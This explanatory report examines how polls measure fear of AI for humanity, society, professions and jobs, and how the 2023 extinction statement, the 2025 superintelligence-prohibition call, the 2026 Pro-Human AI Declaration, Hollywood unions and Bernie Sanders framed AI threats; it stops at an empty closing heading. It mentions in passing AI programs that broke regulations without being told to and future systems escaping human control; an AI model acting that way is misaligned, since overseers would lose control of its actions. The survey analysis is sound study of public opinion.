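# Fear for humanity and fear for jobs: how the public and public figures see the threat from AI

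## Four things people may fear for: humanity, society, a profession, their own job

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things people long thought required a human mind, such as writing a letter, translating it or deciding who gets a loan. In a June 2026 poll by Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling institute, 52% of U.S. adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. These figures don't show what the 52% are concerned about. They may include people who think machines will someday wipe out humankind and people who lost a translation contract last month.

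### What people fear for

People who worry about AI may fear for humanity, for their society, for a profession or for their own job.

Fear for humanity includes, for example, the fear that AI systems will one day outwit their makers and that people will not survive it. In 2023 the polling firm YouGov measured this fear by asking Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Fear for society is the fear of harm to a country that would not destroy it, such as AI leaving millions out of work or an election in which nobody can tell a real video from a fake. Pew covers part of this fear by asking whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years.

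Fear for a profession concerns one line of work. A retired reporter has no job to lose, but he may still think that AI will put local newspapers out of business. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *A new poll reveals what Americans fear about AI taking their jobs* describes a question of this kind, on whether AI would help or hurt people in law, journalism, customer service and other named fields. Fear for one's own job is what a call-center agent feels when her employer starts testing a chatbot. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked only people with jobs how worried they were about AI's impact on their current job. So percentages for this fear usually describe workers, while those for the other three describe all adults.

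Personal worry is worry about what AI will do to oneself, one's own job or one's household. Collective worry is worry about what it will do to society, the country's jobs or humanity. The personal–collective gap is the difference between the two on the same subject, such as job losses. An occupational threat is the possibility that AI removes or degrades the work of a particular profession. It falls between the personal and the collective, because it is close to a personal matter for members of the profession and a collective one for everybody else. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, also describes questions about jobs as ranging from the individual to the whole society.

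A person can fear for one of the four without fearing for the others, even though human extinction would also end society, professions and jobs, because each fear rests on a different belief about what AI will do. A copywriter may fear for her job because she believes software will soon write passable copy for less money, and still think that talk of extinction is science fiction. An AI researcher may believe that future systems could escape human control, but that his own salary is safe for years because companies are bidding for people like him. A nurse may dread fraud and fake news and still be sure that her work has to be done by a person. A 63-year-old lawyer may expect his profession to shrink because firms will stop hiring juniors, but know that he will have retired by then. A junior designer may expect to lose her own job while design as a trade does well, with fewer and better people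 in it.

The fears also differ in timing, since a layoff may come within months and a catastrophe, if it comes, may be decades off. Surveys on automation add to the confusion because some cover the next five years, some the next ten and some the respondent's whole lifetime. A worker can consistently feel safe for the next five years but expect automation to take their job within their lifetime.

### The threat to humanity and the immediate harms

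The threat to humanity is that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers and campaigners also call it existential risk. Permanent loss of control means that people survive but no longer make any important decisions and cannot regain the power to make them.

Polls do not always ask about both extinction and disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard talk for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a wording adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. YouGov's question about the end of the human race covers only extinction. Someone who expects humanity to survive but permanently lose power to AI could truthfully tell YouGov that she is not concerned, yet give a high probability in the Harvard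 survey.

Immediate harms are those that are already occurring or that people expect soon, such as job loss, bias, fraud and misinformation. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), which surveys Americans on policy questions, introduced them to respondents by describing programs already in use that had given incorrect information, made flawed recommendations, broken regulations without being told to, or treated people unfairly by race or gender. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) similarly distinguishes harms that people have already observed, such as loss of privacy and over-reliance on the software, from harms that nobody has observed yet, such as "rogue AI".

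The distinction is not always clear. Some job losses have already happened, and others are forecast. A plague that terrorists designed with AI's help would be worse than an everyday harm but, in most scenarios, would not wipe out humanity. "Immediate" describes when a harm happens, not how large it is.

### Whose warnings count as elite

Political scientists distinguish public opinion from elite opinion, the views of people whose position or fame gives them a wide audience. On AI, this elite consists of AI researchers, heads of AI companies, politicians, celebrities and union leaders. They don't necessarily have special knowledge. A researcher may understand the systems well but know little about how a warehouse or a law office runs. A company head knows things outsiders do not, but also has a product to sell. Some celebrities, such as actors and musicians, have their own professions to worry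 about. Union leaders answer to members who are mostly concerned about their own work.

Public figures choose which fear to talk about, while members of the public in a poll answer whatever question the pollster has written, a difference that is easy to forget when comparing the two groups.

### How the question shapes the answer

Surveys about AI rarely measure what people feel. In a database of survey questions from 2014 to 2023, Dreksler and colleagues found that 88% of the questions in public opinion studies probed knowledge and judgments, 7% behavior and only 4% emotions. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), who reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, criticize researchers for using "perception", "attitude" and "opinion" interchangeably. When a headline reports that some share of the public is "worried" about AI, it usually means that this share chose a worried answer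 from a list, which doesn't show how often they think about AI.

Pollsters present the list of fears in several formats. In a concern rating, respondents place their concern on a scale from "very" to "not at all". In a likelihood question, they estimate how probable an event is. In a forced choice, they must pick one option instead of judging each separately, though some pollsters also use the term for a list on which people must answer yes or no to every item. In a "most worried about" question, respondents see a longer list and name the item or few items that trouble them most.

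Suppose a pollster asks 100 adults about the fear that AI will wipe out humanity, using all four formats. Ten think it likely and fear it more than anything else AI might do. Fifteen also think it likely but worry more about jobs, which they expect to go sooner. Twenty-five think it unlikely but are still concerned because it would be so terrible. The other fifty think it unlikely and do not worry about it. The forced choice is between AI ending humanity and AI taking jobs. The "most worried about" list includes AI alongside war, prices, crime, illness and a dozen other troubles.

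| What the respondents believe | People | Rate themselves concerned | Call it likely | Choose humanity over jobs | Most worried about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, and the worst thing AI could do | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Likely, but job losses worry them more | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikely, but terrible enough to concern them | 25 | 25 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Unlikely, and no worry | 50 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
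| **All** | **100** | **50** | **25** | **40** | **4** |

The share who "fear extinction from AI" ranges from 4% to 50% across the table's columns, even though nobody's opinion changes.

The concern rating gives the highest figure because it includes both people who expect the event and people who merely find it awful to imagine. Dreksler and colleagues note that real polls about concern often leave unclear whether respondents have taken into account how unlikely the event is, and usually also whether they are answering for themselves or for society.

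The forced choice counts ten people who have no such fear but had to pick an option. The result also depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns on AI, found a similar effect when it asked about policies. In its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 78% of likely voters preferred mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation, and 66% when it was an outright ban.

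Fewer people tend to name AI when a poll asks what they are most worried about, because AI then competes with everything else in their lives. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that, of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% put it among their top two issues. These figures come from different questions, so neither is the true measure of concern about AI. Comparing two polls, or two fears within one poll, is fair only if the question format is the same.

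Questions about likelihood produce numbers, which can be less exact than they look. In a small and informal poll, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, some Americans typed the probability of an AI catastrophe into a box, some moved a slider and some pressed a button marked with a range. Those with buttons gave substantially lower answers, perhaps because the lowest buttons made very small probabilities seem like acceptable answers. The average was 24% and the median, the answer of the person in the middle, was 11%, and a writer could report either as what the public believes.

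Pollsters also ask people whether they agree with a statement, but less educated and less informed respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they get, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*.

Pollsters measure the effect of wording with a split sample, in which random halves of the respondents get different versions of a question. Because the halves are random, a clear difference in their answers must come from the wording. In January 2002 Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy. In the other half, where "the war on terrorism" replaced "foreign policy", 33% did. A rise in worry between two years is also weak evidence of a real change unless the question stayed the same, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long-run, comparable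 data on opinion about AI are rare.

### Who answers, and who pays

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being invited. Pew, for example, recruits its panel by mailing letters to randomly drawn home addresses. An opt-in online panel consists of people who signed up themselves, often through an advertisement or a website that pays for completed surveys. The pollster then selects among them and weights their answers, counting some more heavily than others, so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education.

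Opt-in samples are cheaper than probability-based panels but less accurate. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three samples of each kind, nearly 30,000 adults in all, who were asked the same questions in 2021. It checks their answers against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys and records. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error reached 11.2 points. Much of the error seems to come from people who click "yes" to almost anything to finish. This matters for polls about AI because many use opt-in panels, and young adults' fears are of wide interest. Only 18% of the surveys in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used had probability samples.

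The margin of error describes how far a result may stray through the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the share that gave an answer, *n* is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the value that makes the range capture the truth in 95 samples out of 100. With 1,000 respondents and a share of 50%, the margin is about 3 points, so that the true share probably lies between 47% and 53%. For 200 of those respondents, say the union members among them, it is 6.9 points, as AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) works out for a subgroup of that size. (AAPOR is the American pollsters' professional association.) A gap of five points between union members and others could then easily be noise.

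The margin-of-error formula strictly holds only for probability samples. AAPOR advises against reporting such margins for other samples, but pollsters do so anyway. YouGov, for example, gave a margin of 3.8 points for its August 2025 poll of 1,128 people from its opt-in panel. That margin is a rough guide to chance variation, but it doesn't account for how people who join survey panels differ from people who don't.

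AAPOR's *A Journalist's Guide to Understanding Polls & Surveys* adds two checks. The first is the date, since opinion just after dramatic news may differ from opinion a few months later. This applies to the polls taken after the warnings of September 2026. The second is who paid for the poll and whether they have a stake in the result, as sponsors of AI polls often do. For example, GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026) covers a poll in which 75% of Massachusetts voters backed a bill on AI. Anthropic, an AI developer that has long favored stronger government oversight than many of its competitors do, sponsored the poll.

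A sponsor with an interest in the outcome can shape a survey without faking anything, by choosing the wording, deciding what the rival option will be, and publishing the results it likes. Dreksler and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at the questions and the full results before the summary. They also point out that funding can affect which topics are surveyed, so a fear that interests no funder may go unmeasured.

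## Statements by scientists and public figures on extinction and superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026 two American nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, gathered signatures for three texts on advanced AI. Unlike people who answer a poll in private, signatories publicly put their names to a text that somebody else drafted, sometimes next to people they would normally avoid, so the organizers look for words that all of them can accept. The first text is entirely about extinction, while the third covers work at some length and doesn't mention extinction.

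### One sentence on extinction, May 2023

The Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence, 22-word statement on May 30, 2023. Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not estimate the risk, propose a policy or mention jobs. TRT World's *ChatGPT creator among experts warning of 'extinction risk' by AI* pointed out at the time that it also gives no detail of how AI would threaten humanity's existence.

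The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim than the statement itself makes. A scientist who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand could sign the statement, because she may feel that even such a chance deserves the attention that pandemics get, but she could hardly agree with the headline.

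The statement was deliberately vague. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that a short text could unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. Some industry leaders had until then voiced their concerns only in private. In the press release, Hendrycks listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as more immediate risks, but not job loss.

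More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers initially signed the statement. They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from the leadership of Meta, which owns Facebook, signed. The best-known scientists to sign were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*.

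Few were politicians or entertainers. The displayed names include the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, a former president of Estonia, a former prime minister of Nepal, two British peers, the musician Grimes and the actor Ramy Youssef, but no union representatives.

### A call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They would lift it only once scientists broadly agree that people can build such AI safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports building it.

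Those lines mention neither extinction nor jobs, but the preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* mentions both. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its list of concerns starts with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", continues with freedom, civil liberties, dignity, control and national security, and ends with "even potential human extinction". A reader who finds extinction far-fetched therefore sees several more ordinary reasons to sign before reaching it.

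The two conditions also address different fears. If scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, people would have much less reason to fear extinction. But even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do everybody's work for less money, and the public could withhold its consent for that reason alone.

Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had signed in 2023 and signed again, but the organizers also recruited people outside science. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* lists Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the musician will.i.am, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the billionaire Richard Branson. Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, both on the American right, signed too. The institute had sought their signatures to reach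 President Trump's supporters. Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote to the heads of all major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign.

Their reasons varied, and few concerned extinction. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), quotes eleven signatories besides the institute's own leaders. The institute's website dates the release five months after the launch. Two of the eleven, Russell and the former Pentagon official Mark Beall, use the word "extinction", and none mentions jobs. Most object to machines that nobody can control. Gordon-Levitt complains about AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies", which has little to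 do with superintelligence as the preamble uses the term.

The number of people who have signed the statement is uncertain. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 on launch day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000. In July 2026 the statement's own website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition on the site of Ekō, a campaign group. The Future of Life Institute gives 134,015 elsewhere on its site. The institute checks signatures by email and filters out spam and duplicates, but anyone can sign online, so the totals mostly measure how widely the link was shared.

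In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark concluded from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the other 95% presumably include people with no opinion and people who would accept fast development under some rules. The 64% figure is a better measure of support for the statement.

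### The Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026

The third text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is much longer, with 33 principles under five headings. A coalition brought together by the Future of Life Institute issued it on March 4, 2026. The first heading is "Keeping Humans in Charge", and the others cover concentrated power, human experience, liberty and the accountability of companies. The principles include labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives in some cases of serious harm. The declaration mentions jobs, work and shared prosperity but doesn't use the word "extinction", although the signatories repeat the demand to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support.

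This time the organizers sought support from organizations as well as individuals. More than 40 organizations backed the declaration at launch, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) names three from organized labor: the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the largest American union federation. The Tech Institute also contributed a supplement on work and dignity. Other backers included the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again, as did Bengio and Russell, who signed all three texts. By December 2026, 908 people and 313 organizations supported the declaration.

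According to *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a summary on the news aggregator Ground News, the organizers deliberately left out AI company heads Altman and xAI owner Elon Musk out of concern about concentrated corporate power.

This text also came with a poll, an online survey of 1,004 likely voters in February 2026. Its report, *AI Principles*, shows that 80% chose a statement beginning "AI should serve people, not replace them", while 10% chose a rival statement that argued for speed, light regulation and leaving decisions to markets. But the winning statement also covers children, privacy, monopolies and legal responsibility, so anyone who cared about one of these had a reason to choose it. When the pollsters asked about single principles, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI (67% strongly). On prohibiting superintelligence, 69% agreed (45%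 strongly) and 24% were not sure.

The pollsters' 67% and 45% are shares of all respondents, so even for the prohibition, strong supporters outnumbered all opponents by about five to one.

### Whether jobs brought in the new signatories

| | May 2023 | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met | 33 principles, including the prohibition |
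| Extinction | In the statement | In the preamble, last on the list | Absent |
| Jobs and work | Absent | In the preamble, as "economic obsolescence" | In the principles |
| Heads of leading AI companies | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | None among those announced | None; organizers left them out |
| Unions | None among names on display | None among those announced | Several |
| Support at launch | Over 350 people | Over 700 people | Over 100 people and 40 organizations |

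Unions joined only the 2026 declaration, the one text whose principles cover work, but the wording may not be what brought them in. The coalition drafted the declaration at a series of workshops, so the unions may have added work to the text themselves. The organizers also invited organizations in 2026, while the earlier statements were for individuals. And the preamble of the October 2025 statement listed economic obsolescence first, yet no union was among the announced signatories.

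The Future of Life Institute had already warned about the automation of jobs in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, in an open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Musk was the letter's most prominent signatory. The May 2023 sentence therefore differs from the later texts partly because they had different organizers. The Center for AI Safety wanted agreement on one neglected risk, while the Future of Life Institute wanted a broad movement against a particular kind of AI.

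The company heads probably dropped out more because of the demand for a prohibition than because of jobs. A chief executive can call the risk of extinction a global priority and keep building AI, but he can't easily sign a call to prohibit his company's stated goal.

The newer signatories share a dislike of AI replacing people. Prince Harry wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it", and Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, talked in March 2026 of a "race-to-replace humans" that would eliminate jobs. The word "replace" suits a coalition because a teacher can take it to mean that software will do her job, while a computer scientist can take it to mean that machines will run the world.

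### Company heads on humanity and on jobs

Some company heads warn about both extinction and job losses. Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, and in May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The jobs forecast is far more specific than the extinction statement. It names a group of workers and a period, so it can be checked by 2030. After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, Amodei published an essay on how industry and government could slow the most advanced AI, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the idea, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. Among politicians, Senator Bernie Sanders also speaks about jobs and human control of AI.

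Sam Altman treats the threat to humanity and the threat to jobs separately. In May 2023 he told journalists in Paris that if something went wrong with AI, "no gas mask is going to help you". In 2026 he admitted that OpenAI had been wrong about AI's social and economic effects but played down talk of a "jobs apocalypse", according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*.

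Others are relaxed about both. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that company bosses were using AI as an easy excuse for layoffs they wanted to make anyway. A year earlier, at a technology fair in Paris, he had said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and had objected both to the idea that AI is too frightening for others to build and to the idea that everyone will lose their jobs. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, expects AI to create a labor shortage, because new kinds of work will appear. On the threat to humanity, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in December 2023 that AI was more likely to save people than to destroy them. (Fridman had signed the extinction statement.)

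TechRadar's writer complains that nobody knows what Bezos's new jobs will be. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute Bezos, since nobody in 1990 could have described a web designer's work. Huang's claim is easier to test. If he is right, the companies that blame AI for layoffs should have automated little of the work their dismissed employees did.

Meta's position has shifted. None of its leaders signed in 2023, and in 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was still promising new industries and jobs. But in November 2026 its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. He said the industry should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.

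### Whether the warnings serve the companies

On the day the extinction statement came out, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. Critics had similarly attacked the March 2023 letter, which the linguist Emily Bender called "dripping with AI hype".

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in the magazine Undark that AI companies gain when the public focuses on extinction, though he knows many of the signatories and believes that most are sincere. In his view, a distant threat costs the companies little, while dealing with biased systems, displaced workers and rising energy use takes staff and money, which shareholders dislike. He predicted that action against extinction would consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

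Calo argued that the warning also benefits companies as advertising, because a technology that could end humanity must be very powerful. Businesses and schools may fear being left behind without AI, and governments may go easy on regulation for fear that China will get ahead. He pointed out that Altman, one of the signatories, had warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if the rules there became too burdensome. Calo also argued that because attention is limited, concern about extinction draws it away from present harms. Researchers have since tested this claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, in an experiment.

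Part of the argument rests on Calo's judgment that the risk is low. In 2023 he saw no obvious path from programs that predict the next word to an AI that could escape every effort to contain it. That judgment has held up poorly, at least about what AI can do. As late as October 2025, CBS News could illustrate the industry's boasting with an OpenAI researcher's claim that ChatGPT had solved open mathematical problems, when it had only found the answers online. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, until then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Very capable AI may still be controllable, but it has become harder to argue that the companies are merely exaggerating what a weak product can do.

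The usual reply to the charge of self-interest, that many signatories have no stake in the companies, is only partly true of the 2023 statement. Of the first 50 signatories listed on the page of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, 20 gave a job at a company that develops AI, and most of the other 30 are academics. Signatories further down the list who do not sell AI include the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer, a former chair of the American nuclear regulator and a professor of infectious diseases. The list also includes professors who work part-time for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so an academic title does not guarantee independence.

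The charge that these warnings are free advertising fits the later texts badly. A company that wanted publicity would not choose a campaign to outlaw its main goal, and the company heads stayed away from that campaign. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Many of them would presumably lose money if development slowed. A slowdown that binds everybody could still suit whoever is ahead, but that motive would not explain the warning from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that people building AI really do believe it could kill everyone, and that "this is not a marketing stunt", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading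 AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Some company leaders who warn that AI could cause human extinction continue to build it. Musk was quietly founding his own AI company in March 2023 while he was asking others to pause. Hypocrisy is one explanation, but Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* offers others that are compatible with sincere fear. Company leaders may think that the benefits outweigh the danger, or that they can only learn to make such systems safe by building them. They also expect a less careful rival to build them first if they stop. Tegmark, who wants to ban what they are building, says he sympathizes with them because they are stuck in this race.

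Calo's advertising argument applies at least as well to forecasts about jobs. An employer who reads that AI will soon do the work of junior analysts learns what the product is for and roughly how much money it could save. That makes Amodei's forecast a better sales pitch than his signature on the extinction statement, whatever his motives. Huang, who sells the chips AI runs on, can also benefit from reassuring people, because a public that expects new jobs is less likely to demand limits on AI.

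People outside the industry have interests too. Unions and actors have their own work at stake, and the Future of Life Institute, which planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign in 2026, needs the public to take its cause seriously. A bishop or a prince who signs a statement has no product to promote, but he has probably learned about the danger from the same few scientists as everybody else, so a thousand such signatures add little to the evidence that the danger is real.

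## Two campaigns that began with jobs: Hollywood's unions and Bernie Sanders

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union that backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026, first took up AI to protect its members' work. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who has twice run for president, also started with jobs. Both later warned of larger dangers. The unions kept bargaining for their members, but by September 2026 Sanders was putting human survival ahead of jobs.

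### What the strikers of 2023 wanted and won

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, was on strike from May 2 to September 27, 2023. SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 actors and other performers, was on strike from July 14 to November 9. The two unions had not been on strike together since 1960. Both were negotiating with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios and streaming services. AI was only one reason for the strikes, because both unions also wanted more money from streaming.

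The writers demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that its output not count as source material, and that studios not train it on scripts by guild members. The second demand was about pay. A writer who adapts a novel usually earns less, and gets a lesser credit, than one who writes an original script. If a chatbot's rough story counted as source material, a studio could generate one in a minute and pay the writer who turned it into a usable script as an adapter. The studios at first rejected the demands and offered yearly meetings about new technology.

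The actors feared losing control over how their faces and voices were used. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said in July 2023 that the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans forever. The studios denied this, saying their proposal let them use a scan only in the film the actor was hired for and required consent and payment for any other use.

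The writers won most of their first two demands. Under the 2023 contract, nothing that AI produces counts as literary or source material, so a chatbot's draft can't reduce a writer's fee or credit. A studio must tell writers if material it gives them comes from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't make them use it. A studio may still generate a story with AI, but the contract removes much of the financial reason to do so. That may be more effective than a ban, since nobody has to detect violations. The two sides did not agree on training, and the guild only reserved the right to argue that it is illegal.

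The actors' contract distinguishes two kinds of digital replica, or computer-made copy of a performer. The first is made from a scan or recording that the actor takes part in while working on a production, and the second from existing footage without the actor's participation. Studios need consent for both, and must describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms. For the first kind, the studio must pay an actor in a speaking part for the days it would have taken to perform the scenes in person. For the second, the actor negotiates a price. Studios may not use replicas of background actors to avoid hiring the minimum number of real ones the contract requires.

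The contract is much weaker on synthetic performers, AI-generated figures that don't resemble any particular actor. To use one, a studio only has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Justine Bateman, an actor and director who had advised the union on AI, objected that the contract allowed such figures at all. About 78% of the SAG-AFTRA members who voted approved the contract, compared with 99% of the writers who voted on theirs.

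Requiring consent protects actors well against copying, but it doesn't help an actor whom a studio neither copies nor hires. In September 2025 the makers of "Tilly Norwood", an AI-generated character, promoted it as an actress looking for an agent, and SAG-AFTRA replied that Tilly Norwood was not an actor. The writers' contract ran until May 1, 2026 and the actors' until June 30, so synthetic performers and the use of members' work for training were left for the 2026 negotiations.

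### From actors to everybody

Fran Drescher, then president of SAG-AFTRA, announced the actors' strike on July 13, 2023. She said that what was happening to actors was "happening across all fields of labor", and that everyone was "in jeopardy of being replaced by machines and big business". She had good reason to appeal to other workers, because many people think of actors as rich, although most members of the union earned too little from acting to qualify for its health plan. A cashier who doesn't care about actors may still care about a fight over machines that could take her own job.

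Drescher first warned of a threat to one occupation, then of a threat to jobs across society. She did not claim that AI would kill anyone or escape control. The union later also widened its claim by supporting the NO FAKES Act, which senators introduced in July 2024. The bill would give every American a right over digital copies of their voice and likeness. A teenager whose classmates put her face into a fake video has the same complaint as a background actor, even though she has no union contract.

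Hollywood's campaign extended to superintelligence in October 2025, when the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Stephen Fry signed the call to prohibit it. SAG-AFTRA itself followed with the declaration of March 2026. But Gordon-Levitt's stated reasons had little to do with human extinction, so Hollywood had not fully moved from fear for jobs to fear for humanity.

Fear for humanity and fear for jobs don't have to go together. The film director James Cameron, who made *The Terminator*, was more afraid for humanity than for his colleagues. Asked about AI during the writers' strike, he said "I warned you guys in 1984" and named the use of AI in weapons as the biggest danger. But he doubted that a machine could write a script that moves an audience, and suggested waiting 20 years to see whether an AI won an Oscar for best screenplay.

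In August 2023 a Gallup poll found that 72% of Americans sympathized more with the striking writers than with the studios, and that 67% sympathized more with the actors. Because the strikes were also about pay, these figures don't show how many people cared about the AI terms.

### Sanders's report: 97 million jobs

Sanders published his main document on jobs, *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, on October 6, 2025. The minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, whose minority he leads, wrote it. Its headline finding is that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years, well over half of the total.

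The staff got this number from ChatGPT. They began with O*NET, a federal catalogue of occupations that breaks each job into tasks, and took 15,638 tasks from 774 occupations. They then asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether AI or other machines could automate each task within ten years: not at all, with a human in the loop, partially, or fully. They averaged the ratings for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplemental ones, and converted the average to a percentage of workers displaced. They multiplied this percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results.

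Suppose an occupation has 200,000 workers, four core tasks and two supplemental ones. The model rates two of the core tasks and both supplemental tasks as fully automatable, and the other two core tasks as not automatable at all. The weighted score is then

(2 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (4 × 2 + 2 × 1) = 6/10 = 60%

and the method counts 120,000 jobs as lost.

The method's weak step is the last one, which turns automated tasks into lost jobs. If software takes over 60% of a nurse's tasks, a hospital might dismiss 60% of its nurses, but it might also keep them all and let them spend more time with patients. The report counts 40% of registered nurses, or 1.3 million people, as losing their jobs. The method also leaves out any new work that cheaper services would create, and it assumes that employers will use machines for everything the machines could do. The ratings are rough estimates from one model,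 and a different model or prompt might produce different ones. An exact figure, such as 3,310,372 fast food and counter workers losing their jobs, therefore makes little sense.

The staff admitted much of this. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen", that the analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT", and that it showed one potential future in which companies push ahead aggressively. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025), the first article about the report, also called it a "ChatGPT-based analysis". But in a Senate speech in February 2026, Sanders called it a "well-researched report" and repeated the figures for truck drivers, accountants and fast food workers without mentioning ChatGPT. He also cited stronger evidence, a Stanford study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among young workers in jobs exposed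 to AI, such as programming and customer service.

The staff left some creative occupations out of the calculation, though writers and actors had fought the best-known labor dispute over AI two years earlier. The report is about the whole workforce, and so are its remedies, which include a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a tax on robots, more than doubling union membership and giving workers at least 20% of the stock of large companies. Sanders had supported several of these long before ChatGPT existed, and AI gave him a new argument for them.

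The executive summary does not mention extinction, but the staff came close to the subject. They wrote that software engineers were now "creating their replacements", who could in turn create replacements of their own. They also quoted Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who had told investors that the company's AI systems were beginning to improve themselves and that superintelligence was in sight. The quotation appears in a table of companies that were laying off workers, as evidence about jobs.

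### How survival overtook jobs

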